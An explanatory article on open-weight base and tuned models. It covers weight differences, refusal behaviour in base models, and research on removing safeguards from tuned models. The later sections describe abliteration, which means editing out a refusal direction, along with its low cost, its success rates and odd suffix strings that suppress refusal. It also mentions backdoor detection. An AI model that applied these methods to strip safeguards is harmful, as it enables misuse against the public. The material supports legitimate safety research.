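# Open-weight base models and the removal of safeguards from their tuned versions

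## Base models, tuned models and how they can be compared

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model computes. Developers usually build such a model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second turns the base model into a tuned model, usually labelled "instruct" or "chat", which answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests.

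Many developers publish both a base model and its tuned version. The model card of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, for instance, lists pretrained and instruction-tuned variants. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a release that includes every stage and checkpoint of the model's training, but Alibaba has not published a base model for Qwen 3 32B.

A safeguard is any trained behaviour or removal of knowledge meant to prevent harmful use, such as a tuned model's refusals. People who have a model's weights can tamper with its safeguards. They have retrained thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A published base model is a copy of the same model from before developers added most of the safeguards, so it might make tampering easier. It might also add very little,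 since tampering with the tuned model alone already works.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining starts from weights that are more or less random. The training procedure compares the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment in a text with the one that actually follows, then adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

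The resulting base model has learned a great deal of information but does not reliably respond helpfully. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because questions often come in lists.

Post-training further adjusts the weights produced by pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and the procedure rewards some and penalises others based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Models learn most refusals during post-training, when the developer includes harmful requests and demonstrates or rewards declining them. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as needing only moderate computing power but a lot of human labour.

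### Why the two sets of weights line up

Post-training changes the values of a model's weights but not its architecture. The weights are stored in tables, and each one can be located by its layer, table, row and column. Every weight in the base model therefore has a counterpart in the same position in the tuned model, and anyone with both files can compare them weight by weight.

The comparison is informative because a tuned model starts with its base model's weights, and most of them change little during tuning. A shared layout alone would not be enough. *ZipLLM* (2025), a study of how to store models in less space, subtracted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta with eight billion weights, from those of three tuned versions. The differences were small and clustered around zero. The same subtraction with models from the Mistral 7B family, whose architecture is almost identical,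 gave much larger, less structured differences. Mistral's developers trained it separately, so there is no reason for a weight at a given position to have the same function as its counterpart in Llama.

A tuned model's weights are similar enough to its base model's to show that the two are related. *ZipLLM* compared 311 models from four families by counting how many binary digits differ per weight, and used a simple cut-off on that count to identify whether models belonged to the same family with 93.5 per cent accuracy. Within a family, most of the differing digits were the least significant ones, and the sign of a weight almost never changed.

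The share of weights that change depends on the kind of post-training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights effectively unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread thinly across nearly every table of weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the count with a test of "unchanged" suited to the 16-bit format in which models usually store their weights. The ranges were wider, at 36 to 92 per cent after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, but the contrast was the same.

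Rounding is part of the explanation. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the 16-bit format cannot record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. If training raises a weight of 0.5 by 0.001, the file still stores 0.5. Reinforcement learning changes weights in very small steps, and rounding erases many of them.

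Most tuned models have had supervised fine-tuning at some point, so comparing one with its base will usually show that most weights have changed, nearly all of them slightly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an exception. Its developer applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged.

### The weight difference

The weight difference is the result of subtracting each of the base model's weights from the corresponding weight in the tuned model. For example, if a model's three weights are (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) before post-training and (2.1, 0.2, 0.5) afterwards, the weight difference is (0.1, -0.8, 0). Almost all of the change is in the second weight. Resetting it to 1.0 gives (2.1, 1.0, 0.5), which undoes 0.8 of the total change of 0.9 and leaves the other two tuned weights unchanged.

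Someone who has only the tuned model sees (2.1, 0.2, 0.5). They cannot tell from the file that the 0.2 is the number that changed, or that it was 1.0 before tuning.

The toy example makes the method look more informative than it is, because it treats the size of a change as a measure of its importance. In a real network, a small change in one place can alter behaviour more than a large one elsewhere. The subtraction therefore shows where post-training changed the network, but not which changes produced which behaviour.

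Researchers have studied the weight difference directly since *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which called it a "task vector" and showed that one can add it, subtract it or combine it with others. Adding all of it to the base model reproduces the tuned model by definition, but it can also work on a different model of the same family. In *Chat Vector* (2023), Huang, Li and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference between Meta's chat and base versions. The resulting model followed instructions and declined inappropriate requests in Chinese, although Meta had done its post-training mostly in English. GPT-4 rated its answers 7.03 out of 10, against 6.13 for a version with conventional fine-tuning in Chinese. An automatic toxicity score fell from 0.16 to 0.07.

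The conventional route did better on a second Chinese model, scoring 7.58 against 7.07 for the added difference. Adding the difference at half strength brought that model's score down to 4.61, so the effect does not simply scale with strength.

This experiment matters for safeguards because a single addition added instruction-following, conversational manner and refusal all at once. Subtracting the whole difference from a tuned model likewise removes all three and returns the base model, which the person already had. A base model gives someone new control over the tuned one only if they can separate the part of the difference that produces refusal from the part that makes the model useful.

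### Activations, directions and patching

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer and each position as it processes text. They change with the text, while the weights stay the same. At any one layer and position, the activations form a list, typically thousands of numbers long, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

A direction in a model's activation space sometimes corresponds to something a person can name. Researchers commonly find such a direction by comparing average activations. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations on true statements and on false ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a truthfulness direction, and how far an activation lies along it indicates whether the model treats the statement as true. Researchers construct the refusal direction,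 along which a model's tendency to refuse varies, in the same way.

Removing a direction from an activation means subtracting the activation's component along that direction. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (0, 1), the component is 4, and subtracting it leaves (3, 0). Whatever the model represented with the first number is unchanged, but later parts of the network that depended on the second number now receive a zero. The same arithmetic works for directions that involve more than one number, as most real ones do.

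Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another to find out what they cause. Du and colleagues used it to locate factual knowledge. They ran the model on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and stored its activations, then did the same with a false one about Seattle. In a third run, they gave the model the false statement again but swapped in one stored activation from the true run. If the swap moved the model's answer from "false" towards "true", that layer and position carried the relevant fact. They repeated this for every layer and position to produce a map. The maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, so post-training had left the facts in the same places.

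The two runs can also come from different models, because activations in a base model and its tuned version have the same shape. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this as cross-model patching, in which the input stays fixed and only the model changes. The paper compared Llama 7B with two tuned versions of it on a task that required keeping track of which object is where. Copying the output of one small group of components from either tuned version into the base model raised the base model's performance to that of the tuned version.

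Changing a base model's activations along a few directions is sometimes enough to recover most of its tuned version's performance. In an experiment unrelated to safety, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched activations from a tuned model into its base at a single layer. Patching the sixteen directions along which the two models differed most recovered about 91 to 94 per cent of the tuned model's performance. Patching a different set of coordinates, chosen on theoretical grounds, raised accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, while a patch along the difference between the models raised it to 73.0 per cent.

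Such transfers are less dependable than these successes suggest. When Du and colleagues patched activations between models to transfer knowledge, patching from the base into the tuned model nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. They think post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones that the base was never trained to use.

A base model patched with activations from its tuned version can behave like neither model. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a clean transfer in OLMo 2. The base model scored -0.12 on the study's measure and the tuned model scored -0.50, and patching the tuned model's activations into the base model at the right positions brought its score to -0.50. In Apertus, patching lowered the base model's score to -0.48, although the tuned model scored only -0.04. A change in behaviour after patching is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour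 came from the tuned model, unless the patched model behaves as the tuned model does.

Another reason to keep activations and weights apart is that a component can look decisive under activation patching when it only gathers or amplifies a signal that originates earlier, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching*. To find the origin, they move one component's weights from the tuned model into the base and check whether an internal marker of instruction-following reappears. They trace the behaviour from early components, where it seems to originate, through middle layers that collect and route the signal, to later ones that turn it into text. Editing the weights of a component that collects the signal is a different intervention from editing those of its source, and only a comparison of the two models' weights can distinguish them in this way.

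### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Many of a commercial chatbot's protections are outside the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing. The system may include a filter, a separate program that checks inputs and outputs and blocks some of them. The provider may also monitor for misuse and close accounts.

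External safeguards can't be enforced once someone downloads the model, because that person chooses what software to run with the weights and will not choose a filter that gets in their way. Casper and colleagues call such safeguards "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model. The hardware is not much of an obstacle either. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 fits on a single data-centre chip and, in compressed form, on consumer machines.

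The remaining safeguards are those built into the weights during post-training. They come with the file, and removing them takes deliberate tampering. Casper and colleagues doubt that any such safeguard can withstand enough retraining on enough data, and they think the realistic aim is to make removal laborious. The value of a safeguard in the weights then depends on how much work it takes to remove, and a published base model matters to the extent that it reduces that work.

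### Three kinds of access

A person who has only the tuned model has a capable assistant that refuses some requests. They can retrain it, or look for a refusal direction in its activations and edit that out, but they must do so without knowing what any weight was before post-training.

A person with only the base model has little refusal training to remove, but also has no assistant. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt designed to draw assistant-like answers from it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored about the same as the tuned version, 67.6 per cent against 69.1. On school-level arithmetic problems it scored 4 per cent and the tuned version 81. The prompt was not written for arithmetic, and a better one would probably have raised the base model's score. Still, the pattern fits the account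 of pretraining above, in which the base model has the knowledge but lacks the ability to apply it on request. This person can do their own post-training and leave the refusals out. Post-training costs far less than pretraining, and many people do some form of it. *ZipLLM* counted 447,457 tuned models on the sharing platform Hugging Face by early 2025. But it takes data and skill, and the result may fall short of what a large developer achieves.

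A person with both the base and tuned models can do everything described in the two preceding paragraphs. They can also subtract one model's weights from the other's, patch activations between the models, or combine some weights from each into a new model.

The relevant comparison is between what a person can do with both models and what they can do with either one alone. A successful attack that uses both does not show that the base model helped, because the tuned model alone may yield the same result for the same effort. The base model adds something if it lets tampering succeed where it would otherwise fail, preserves more of the tuned model's abilities, or reduces the money and expertise needed. Policy writers make this kind of comparison when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that posed by models and tools already available.

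Researchers have studied refusal more than any other disposition, but the answer may differ for others, such as unlearned knowledge. A developer can train a tuned model to lose its knowledge of, say, some dangerous part of biology. If the published base model still has that knowledge, people can ask the base model instead of recovering it from the tuned one, so the base model could defeat the safeguard without any comparison of weights.

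A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a phrase or pattern that switches on behaviour a model does not otherwise show. Those who want to expose one are usually defenders. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for triggers by comparing the activations of a base model and a tuned model on the same input. Publishing the base lets outsiders run this check, although a trigger already in the base would not stand out in the comparison.

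The last is manner, which includes tone, verbosity, readiness to offer opinions, and any political slant from post-training. The Chinese experiment with Llama 2 suggests that the weight difference carries manner much as it carries refusal. Changing manner is often ordinary customisation rather than misuse, so restricting a technique used for both is awkward.

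## Refusals already present in base models

Most base models tested so far refuse some harmful requests, and one recent model refuses nearly all of them. These results contradict the common assumption that refusal comes entirely from post-training and that going back to the base model therefore removes it.

In 2024 researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. Because a base model only continues text, they formatted each instruction as a user's message to an assistant and let the model write the reply. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests and their tuned versions refused 90 per cent. Both groups refused 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were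 not refusing indiscriminately. Du and colleagues, among others, have since built on this test.

The count is rough because it misses refusals in unusual words and includes replies that apologise and then comply. Small changes to the layout of the text can also change a base model's replies considerably.

### Refusal rates in newer models

Later tests found refusals in newer base models too, at widely varying rates. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three pairs of base and tuned models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested base models on a different set of requests, and Du and colleagues tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

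| Model | Base model refused (%) | Tuned model refused (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.5 | 100 | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 96 | Peng and colleagues |
| Ministral 3 8B | 29.5 | 85.5 | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 98 | Du and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | – | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | – | Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | – | Yu and colleagues |

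Two groups tested the same Llama 3.1 base model with different requests and got 47.5 and 21 per cent, so a single figure of this kind is a loose estimate. The Mistral figure needs extra care because Yu and colleagues used Mistral's tuned version in part of their study and gave it the same label as the base model.

In the extreme case, Qwen3.5 9B, going back from the tuned version to the base would lower the refusal rate on these requests by only 2.5 percentage points. Some tuned models seldom refuse. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70 per cent of clearly harmful requests in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), so it refused no more often than some of the base models in the table.

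### Chatbot text in the training data

One explanation for these refusals is that chatbot answers have contaminated the training data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people have since posted many of its answers online, including refusals. Web text collected after that date will include some of them, and a model trained on that text learns to write similar refusals. The 2024 results partly fit this explanation, since many of the Qwen and Gemma base models' refusals read much like a tuned model's.

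Outsiders can rarely check whether a base model's training data contains AI refusals. Pew Research Center, in *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked since the release of ChatGPT*, analysed 490,000 English-language pages and found that wording typical of AI had become more common on the web. This is evidence of machine-written text in general, but Pew did not count refusals. Searching the training data would settle the matter, but Hugging Face notes in *FineWeb* that the pretraining datasets of leading open models such as Llama 3 are not public.

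LLaMA 1 7B is an exception because Meta collected its training text too early for ChatGPT to have affected it. Its web crawls date from 2017 to 2020, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023). The model still refused about half of the harmful requests in the 2024 test, so ChatGPT's answers in training data cannot fully explain why base models refuse.

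LLaMA 1's refusals, though, tended to be short and blunt, whereas Vicuna 7B, a chat model that other researchers had made from it, explained at length why the request was wrong. Sometimes LLaMA 1 gave what the researchers called an "incompetent refusal", claiming that it did not understand the request or did not know how to help. People often write such things online, and a score based on opening phrases can count them as refusals. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the instruction, so its limited ability may account for some of the difference.

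### Imitating a cautious assistant

The other explanation does not depend on chatbots. The test presents the model with a conversation between a user and an assistant. A human assistant would often refuse a dangerous request, so a model that predicts text well should often predict a refusal.

An informal repeat of the test supports this. Pythia 12B, trained on a public collection of text from 2020, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests. When the text opened by describing the assistant character as helpful and polite, the same model, with its weights unchanged, refused all of them, although many of these were again incompetent refusals.

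A base model also tends to stick to a refusal once it has begun one. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4 judged 68.6 per cent of its replies harmful. When they started each reply with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4 per cent to between 1.0 and 14.1 per cent. Qi and colleagues argue that withholding help after a refusal is a natural pattern in language, which a model should learn in pretraining. Meta's pretraining data for Llama 2 end in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared.

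The assistant character may come largely from pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that separates their default assistant from other characters they can play. When the base models' activations were pushed along this direction, they completed openings such as "My job is to" more often as therapists or consultants, and more often described themselves as friendly or kind. The paper infers that post-training mainly builds on helpful, harmless human characters the base model has already learned. But both base models are more recent than ChatGPT, so chatbot text may have helped shape those characters.

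### Base models that have seen instruction data

A more basic objection is that some of these models are not base models in the strict sense. Alibaba included instruction data and text written by its earlier models in Qwen2's pretraining data. It has not disclosed whether it did the same for Qwen 1.5, the version used in the 2024 test. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which probably left fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests.

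Peng and colleagues similarly suggest that their own results may arise because developers now filter pretraining data for safety or add examples of safe behaviour. If Alibaba did either for Qwen3.5 9B, the base model's refusals are a safeguard added during pretraining rather than a by-product of predicting web text.

Experiments show that developers can deliberately build refusals into a base model during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) rewrote harmful web text as safer material and added dialogues containing refusals. Attacks on the resulting models succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time, down from 38.8 per cent. The clearest evidence about base models comes from *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which tested its models before any fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 9.89 per cent of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92 per cent against one whose pretraining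 data included regular reflections on safety. A variant of the method lowered the rate to 1.01 per cent.

Pretraining data can also affect how well a model's refusals survive attempts to remove them. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) removed a refusal direction from several versions of the small model SmolLM2 1.7B that differed in their safety pretraining. The version that combined every safety measure still refused most harmful requests, while versions with only filtered or rewritten text lost many of their refusals.

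### Whether post-training adds refusal or strengthens it

If post-training only strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had, a refusal direction taken from either model should work in the other. The 2024 researchers found that the tuned model's direction often worked in the base model. Adding a refusal direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88 per cent of harmful requests. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in the Gemma and Qwen base models, but not in LLaMA 1. The researchers concluded that post-training had reinforced an existing mechanism in Gemma and Qwen and had probably changed LLaMA 1 more deeply.

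Du and colleagues tried the reverse, using the base model's refusal direction in the tuned model, and it mostly failed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two models' refusal directions had little in common, although their truthfulness directions were very similar. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95 per cent. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base model's direction cut refusals only from 98 to 87 per cent.

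In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, by contrast, removing the base direction cut the tuned model's refusals from 85 to 13 per cent, close to the 4 per cent reached by removing the tuned model's own direction. Du and colleagues still class this as a failed transfer, partly because adding the base direction made the tuned model refuse only 27 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 68 per cent when they added its own.

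Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The Llama result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because even in the base model, removing the base direction lowered refusals only from 21 to 17 per cent. When a model seldom refuses, researchers have few refusals from which to estimate a direction, so a poor estimate could explain the failed transfer as well as a changed mechanism could.

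One Llama result does not fit the pattern. Du and colleagues also tested a version that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made from the same base using only supervised fine-tuning. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 59 per cent for the base model and 8 per cent for Meta's tuned version. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model so prone to refuse that a small change triggers refusal, and that later training on preferred answers reduced this tendency in Meta's version. But Meta did not build its model on Ai2's, and the two differ in their data as well as their training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

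Yu and colleagues searched each model's individual components for the refusal mechanism and found a set, less than 1 per cent of the whole, that was enough on its own to make the model refuse every harmful request. Disabling it left the models refusing almost nothing and raised their compliance with harmful requests from between 33 and 48 per cent to about 90 per cent. Disabling randomly chosen components had much less effect.

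They then trained Llama 3 8B to refuse and tracked the set during training. Its overlap with the original gradually fell to about 0.6, where 1 means identical. This looks like a mechanism that post-training inherits and partly rebuilds. However, separate searches of the same model found sets with an overlap of only 0.26. The search also selects for refusal, so it may assemble a refusing set from parts that normally have other functions.

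In at least one model, post-training seems to have produced nearly all of the refusal behavior. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared the published training stages of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B. The base model barely refused, and the refusal direction estimated from it had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 harmful requests and had a working refusal direction, which changed little in later stages. Ai2 released this model in 2025, so a base model trained after ChatGPT's release will not necessarily refuse.

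Safety tuning can also change a base model only slightly. When Qi and colleagues compared the tuned and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on harmful answers, the models' predictions differed most over the first few words. A base model that can already continue a refusal may need only a small change to start one. Other training has a larger effect. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three models to refuse, and found that the method changed how the models computed refusal. Training on written reasoning about safety produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models.

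Post-training can therefore be described as strengthening refusal in some models and adding it in others. Pretraining commonly supplies the form of a refusal and some tendency to produce one, while post-training makes refusal reliable and may build new mechanisms for it. Restoring the base weights undoes only the effects of post-training. If the restored model still refuses, the post-training may nonetheless have been completely reversed, which can be checked by giving the base model the same requests in the same format.

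## Removing refusals from the tuned model alone

Editing a tuned model's weights can remove most of its refusals for a few dollars, without using its base model. People have published thousands of models edited this way. A published base model therefore matters for removing refusals only if it offers something this method does not.

Retraining was the first method used to remove refusals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, describes one team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-weight model for under $200. Another team made Llama 2 comply with nearly every request it had previously refused, after about an hour on a consumer graphics card. This retraining requires examples of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. A method published in 2024 works without harmful answers or retraining.

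### The refusal direction

The newer method came from a 2024 study of how refusal works, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 tuned models from five families, the largest with 72 billion weights. For each model, they compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and looked for the single direction that best controlled refusal.

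They tested the direction by removing it and by adding it. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the direction was removed from their activations, the models refused far fewer of the same requests, and many of their answers were harmful. When it was added while the models answered 100 harmless requests, they began refusing those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". These results show that the models need the direction to refuse and that the direction can produce refusal by itself.

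A smaller experiment suggests that ordinary refusals also depend on the direction. Some apparently nonsensical strings make a model comply when a user adds them to a harmful request. In the smallest Qwen model, one such string suppressed the refusal direction, while a random string of the same length left it strong. The experiment tested only one such string in one model, but it links the direction to a way of defeating refusals without tampering with the model.

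Editing the model's weights can also make the removal permanent. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Editing the weights so that no layer can add anything along the refusal direction is mathematically equivalent to removing that direction from the activations at every step. The edited model then runs like any other. This edit became known as abliteration, a name that *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) credits Maxime Labonne with popularising.

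Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model with their method would cost less than $5 in computing. They thought the method made misuse only marginally easier, because people could already remove refusals from open models by retraining them.

### How much refusal the edit removed

Arditi and colleagues scored each reply twice, once for stock phrases of refusal and once with a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

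They also ran a standard test of 159 harmful requests on six of the models. The three Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 7 and 10 per cent of the requests before the edit and between 78 and 84 per cent after it. The three Llama 2 models started at or near zero and reached only 4 to 23 per cent.

The Llama 2 figures understate the effect. The test places the developer's default instructions before every request, and Meta's default for Llama 2 contains explicit safety guidelines. Without those instructions, the edited Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to between 61 and 80 per cent of the requests, while the Qwen results changed little. Anyone running the models can leave the instructions out, so the higher range better reflects what the edit achieves. The wording of the instructions does not fully explain the difference between the Llama 2 and Qwen models, which may also respond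 differently to such instructions.

### Why one direction could be enough

A single direction controls how a model responds to requests as different as those for help with fraud, weapons and harassment, perhaps because the model responds to all of them by refusing. The network could detect many kinds of harm in different ways and combine the results into one signal, which later layers turn into a refusal. Removing that signal would leave the model able to recognise a harmful request, but it would no longer tend to refuse.

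This would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that tuned models differ from their base models mostly over the first few words of a harmful answer. If post-training mainly teaches a model to either help or decline at the start of a reply, a simple signal could determine which it does.

Other research supports the same conclusion. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. It also cites a study in which preference training taught a model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text but did not remove that ability. An edit that removes only the bypass would restore the behaviour without teaching it again.

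These results don't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect and acknowledged that it might represent "harm", "danger", or something without a simple name. They described their work as proof that such a direction exists and expected others to find better ways to estimate it.

### Effects on general ability

An edit that removed refusals by damaging the model would be of little use, so Arditi and colleagues gave the original and edited models the same ability tests. The scores for the largest model in each family changed as follows.

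| Model | MMLU, a broad exam (points) | School arithmetic (points) | TruthfulQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | -0.7 | -2.4 |
| Yi 34B | -1.4 | +0.5 | -3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | -1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | -0.1 | -0.4 | -2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | -0.7 | +0.8 | -1.4 |

The changes in the first two columns are small and go in both directions. The edited models' scores stayed within the 99 per cent confidence intervals of the originals, except in Yi 34B and Qwen 7B.

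Unlike on the other tests, the edited models consistently did worse on TruthfulQA. The test checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods and includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes. A tuned model may score well on some of these by declining to endorse the claim, so removing its tendency to decline could lower its score without reducing its knowledge. Earlier researchers saw a similar drop after retraining models to stop refusing.

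If, as in these results, abliteration lowers a model's scores by a point or two on most tests, a method that also requires the base model cannot preserve much more ability. There is more room for improvement in practice, because Young reports that the tools people use for abliteration differ widely in how much ability the model retains.

### Refusals that are not about safety

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, assembled eleven sets of requests that models decline. Some were for hate speech or help with crimes. Others were too vague to answer, required abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person with a body. The researchers estimated a separate refusal direction for each set in tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

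The directions were clearly different. In Gemma, the similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible requests.

Yet adding almost any of the eleven directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. As the researchers increased the strength, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, in most cases to nearly 100 per cent. The refusals differed mainly in their wording. One direction made Gemma stress that it was not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others led to moral judgements or warnings about the law.

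Removing directions gave less uniform results. Models with a safety direction removed still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were vague, impossible or addressed to a person. Many of these refusals are not safeguards, since asking what an unclear question means does little to hinder someone who wants help with a crime.

On a combined test set, removing the direction for a single kind of refusal reversed between 0 and 74 per cent of refusals, depending on the kind and the model. Removing a component common to all eleven kinds reversed between 70 and 87 per cent. Joad and colleagues write that safety refusals collapsed when they removed the general safety direction, which is hard to reconcile with the combined set, where removing it reversed only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals.

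To explain the overlap, the researchers broke the activations down into smaller features that each respond to a narrower range of text. A small group of features recurred across the different kinds of refusal, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few kinds. A single direction is therefore a fair description of what it takes to change how often these models refuse, but not of how they represent refusal.

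*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reached a similar result with two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. The directions for the two kinds were about 75 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean they were unrelated. Adding one direction changed the vocabulary of a refusal, but the model still refused. The paper recommends that safety tests report each category separately, because an attack that defeats one kind of refusal may leave another intact.

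The base model matters most when the tuned model still refuses some harmful requests after abliteration, because a method that also uses the base model could in principle remove the remaining refusals.

### Larger and newer models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for larger or later models. Many of the largest open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each word. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) tested the edit on one such model with 320 billion weights. It reduced refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven sets of harmful requests, although some categories of refusal partly survived. They detected no loss of ability.

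Larger models do not generally seem much better protected against the edit. In a comparison of 24 open models that Young cites, susceptibility did not vary with size, and the strongest predictors were the developer's method of safety training and the model's architecture.

Refusals might still be harder to remove from newer models than from older ones. The developer of a widely used removal tool had reported that edits based on a refusal direction increasingly failed on recent releases. Young tested this in November 2026 with five pairs of older and newer models: two pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and one each from Google's Gemma, Ai2's OLMo and Mistral Small. All the edits had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how far they could shift the model's output. A separate model judged how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

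After the edits, newer models did not consistently refuse more often than their predecessors. With edits based on a refusal direction, the difference in refusal rate between the newer and older model in each pair ranged from −1 to +37 percentage points. With a different kind of edit, which does not rely on a direction, it ranged from −26 to +34 points. Only OLMo's increase after direction-based edits was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

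The Gemma pair shows how such a comparison can mislead. On the public sets of harmful requests, the newer Gemma model was less resistant to direction-based edits than the older one. It appeared more resistant because of its results on a collection of requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. One edit of the newer model left it refusing more often than it had before.

The edits produced these figures within a fixed budget, and a person with more time might remove more refusals. The second kind of edit was also run only once on each model, and nobody has checked the automatic judge against human ratings of edited models. The results do show that not every generation of models resists the edit better than the last. Where a newer model does resist, its developer may have trained it differently, although researchers have also built defences aimed specifically at abliteration.

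### Changes beyond refusal

People who promote abliteration often describe it as surgical. Arditi and colleagues reported preliminary experiments in which the edit did not seem to change a model's personality outside refusal. Standard ability tests would not reveal a personality change, because they measure whether a model answers correctly, not which answer it favors when the correct one is uncertain.

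Fafuła looked for a change of this kind with a task that models never refuse. Two tuned models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, and an abliterated version of each had to predict whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall. The task covered 60 companies over 18 weeks, and each model made every prediction five times, giving 21,600 decisions in total. All four models received the same evidence and instructions. Weekly share movements are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between the models would reflect inclination more than skill.

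The abliterated models were more optimistic than the originals. Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often after the edit, and Qwen did so 7.4 points more often. This is the most reliable result in the study because Fafuła registered the hypothesis before collecting the data.

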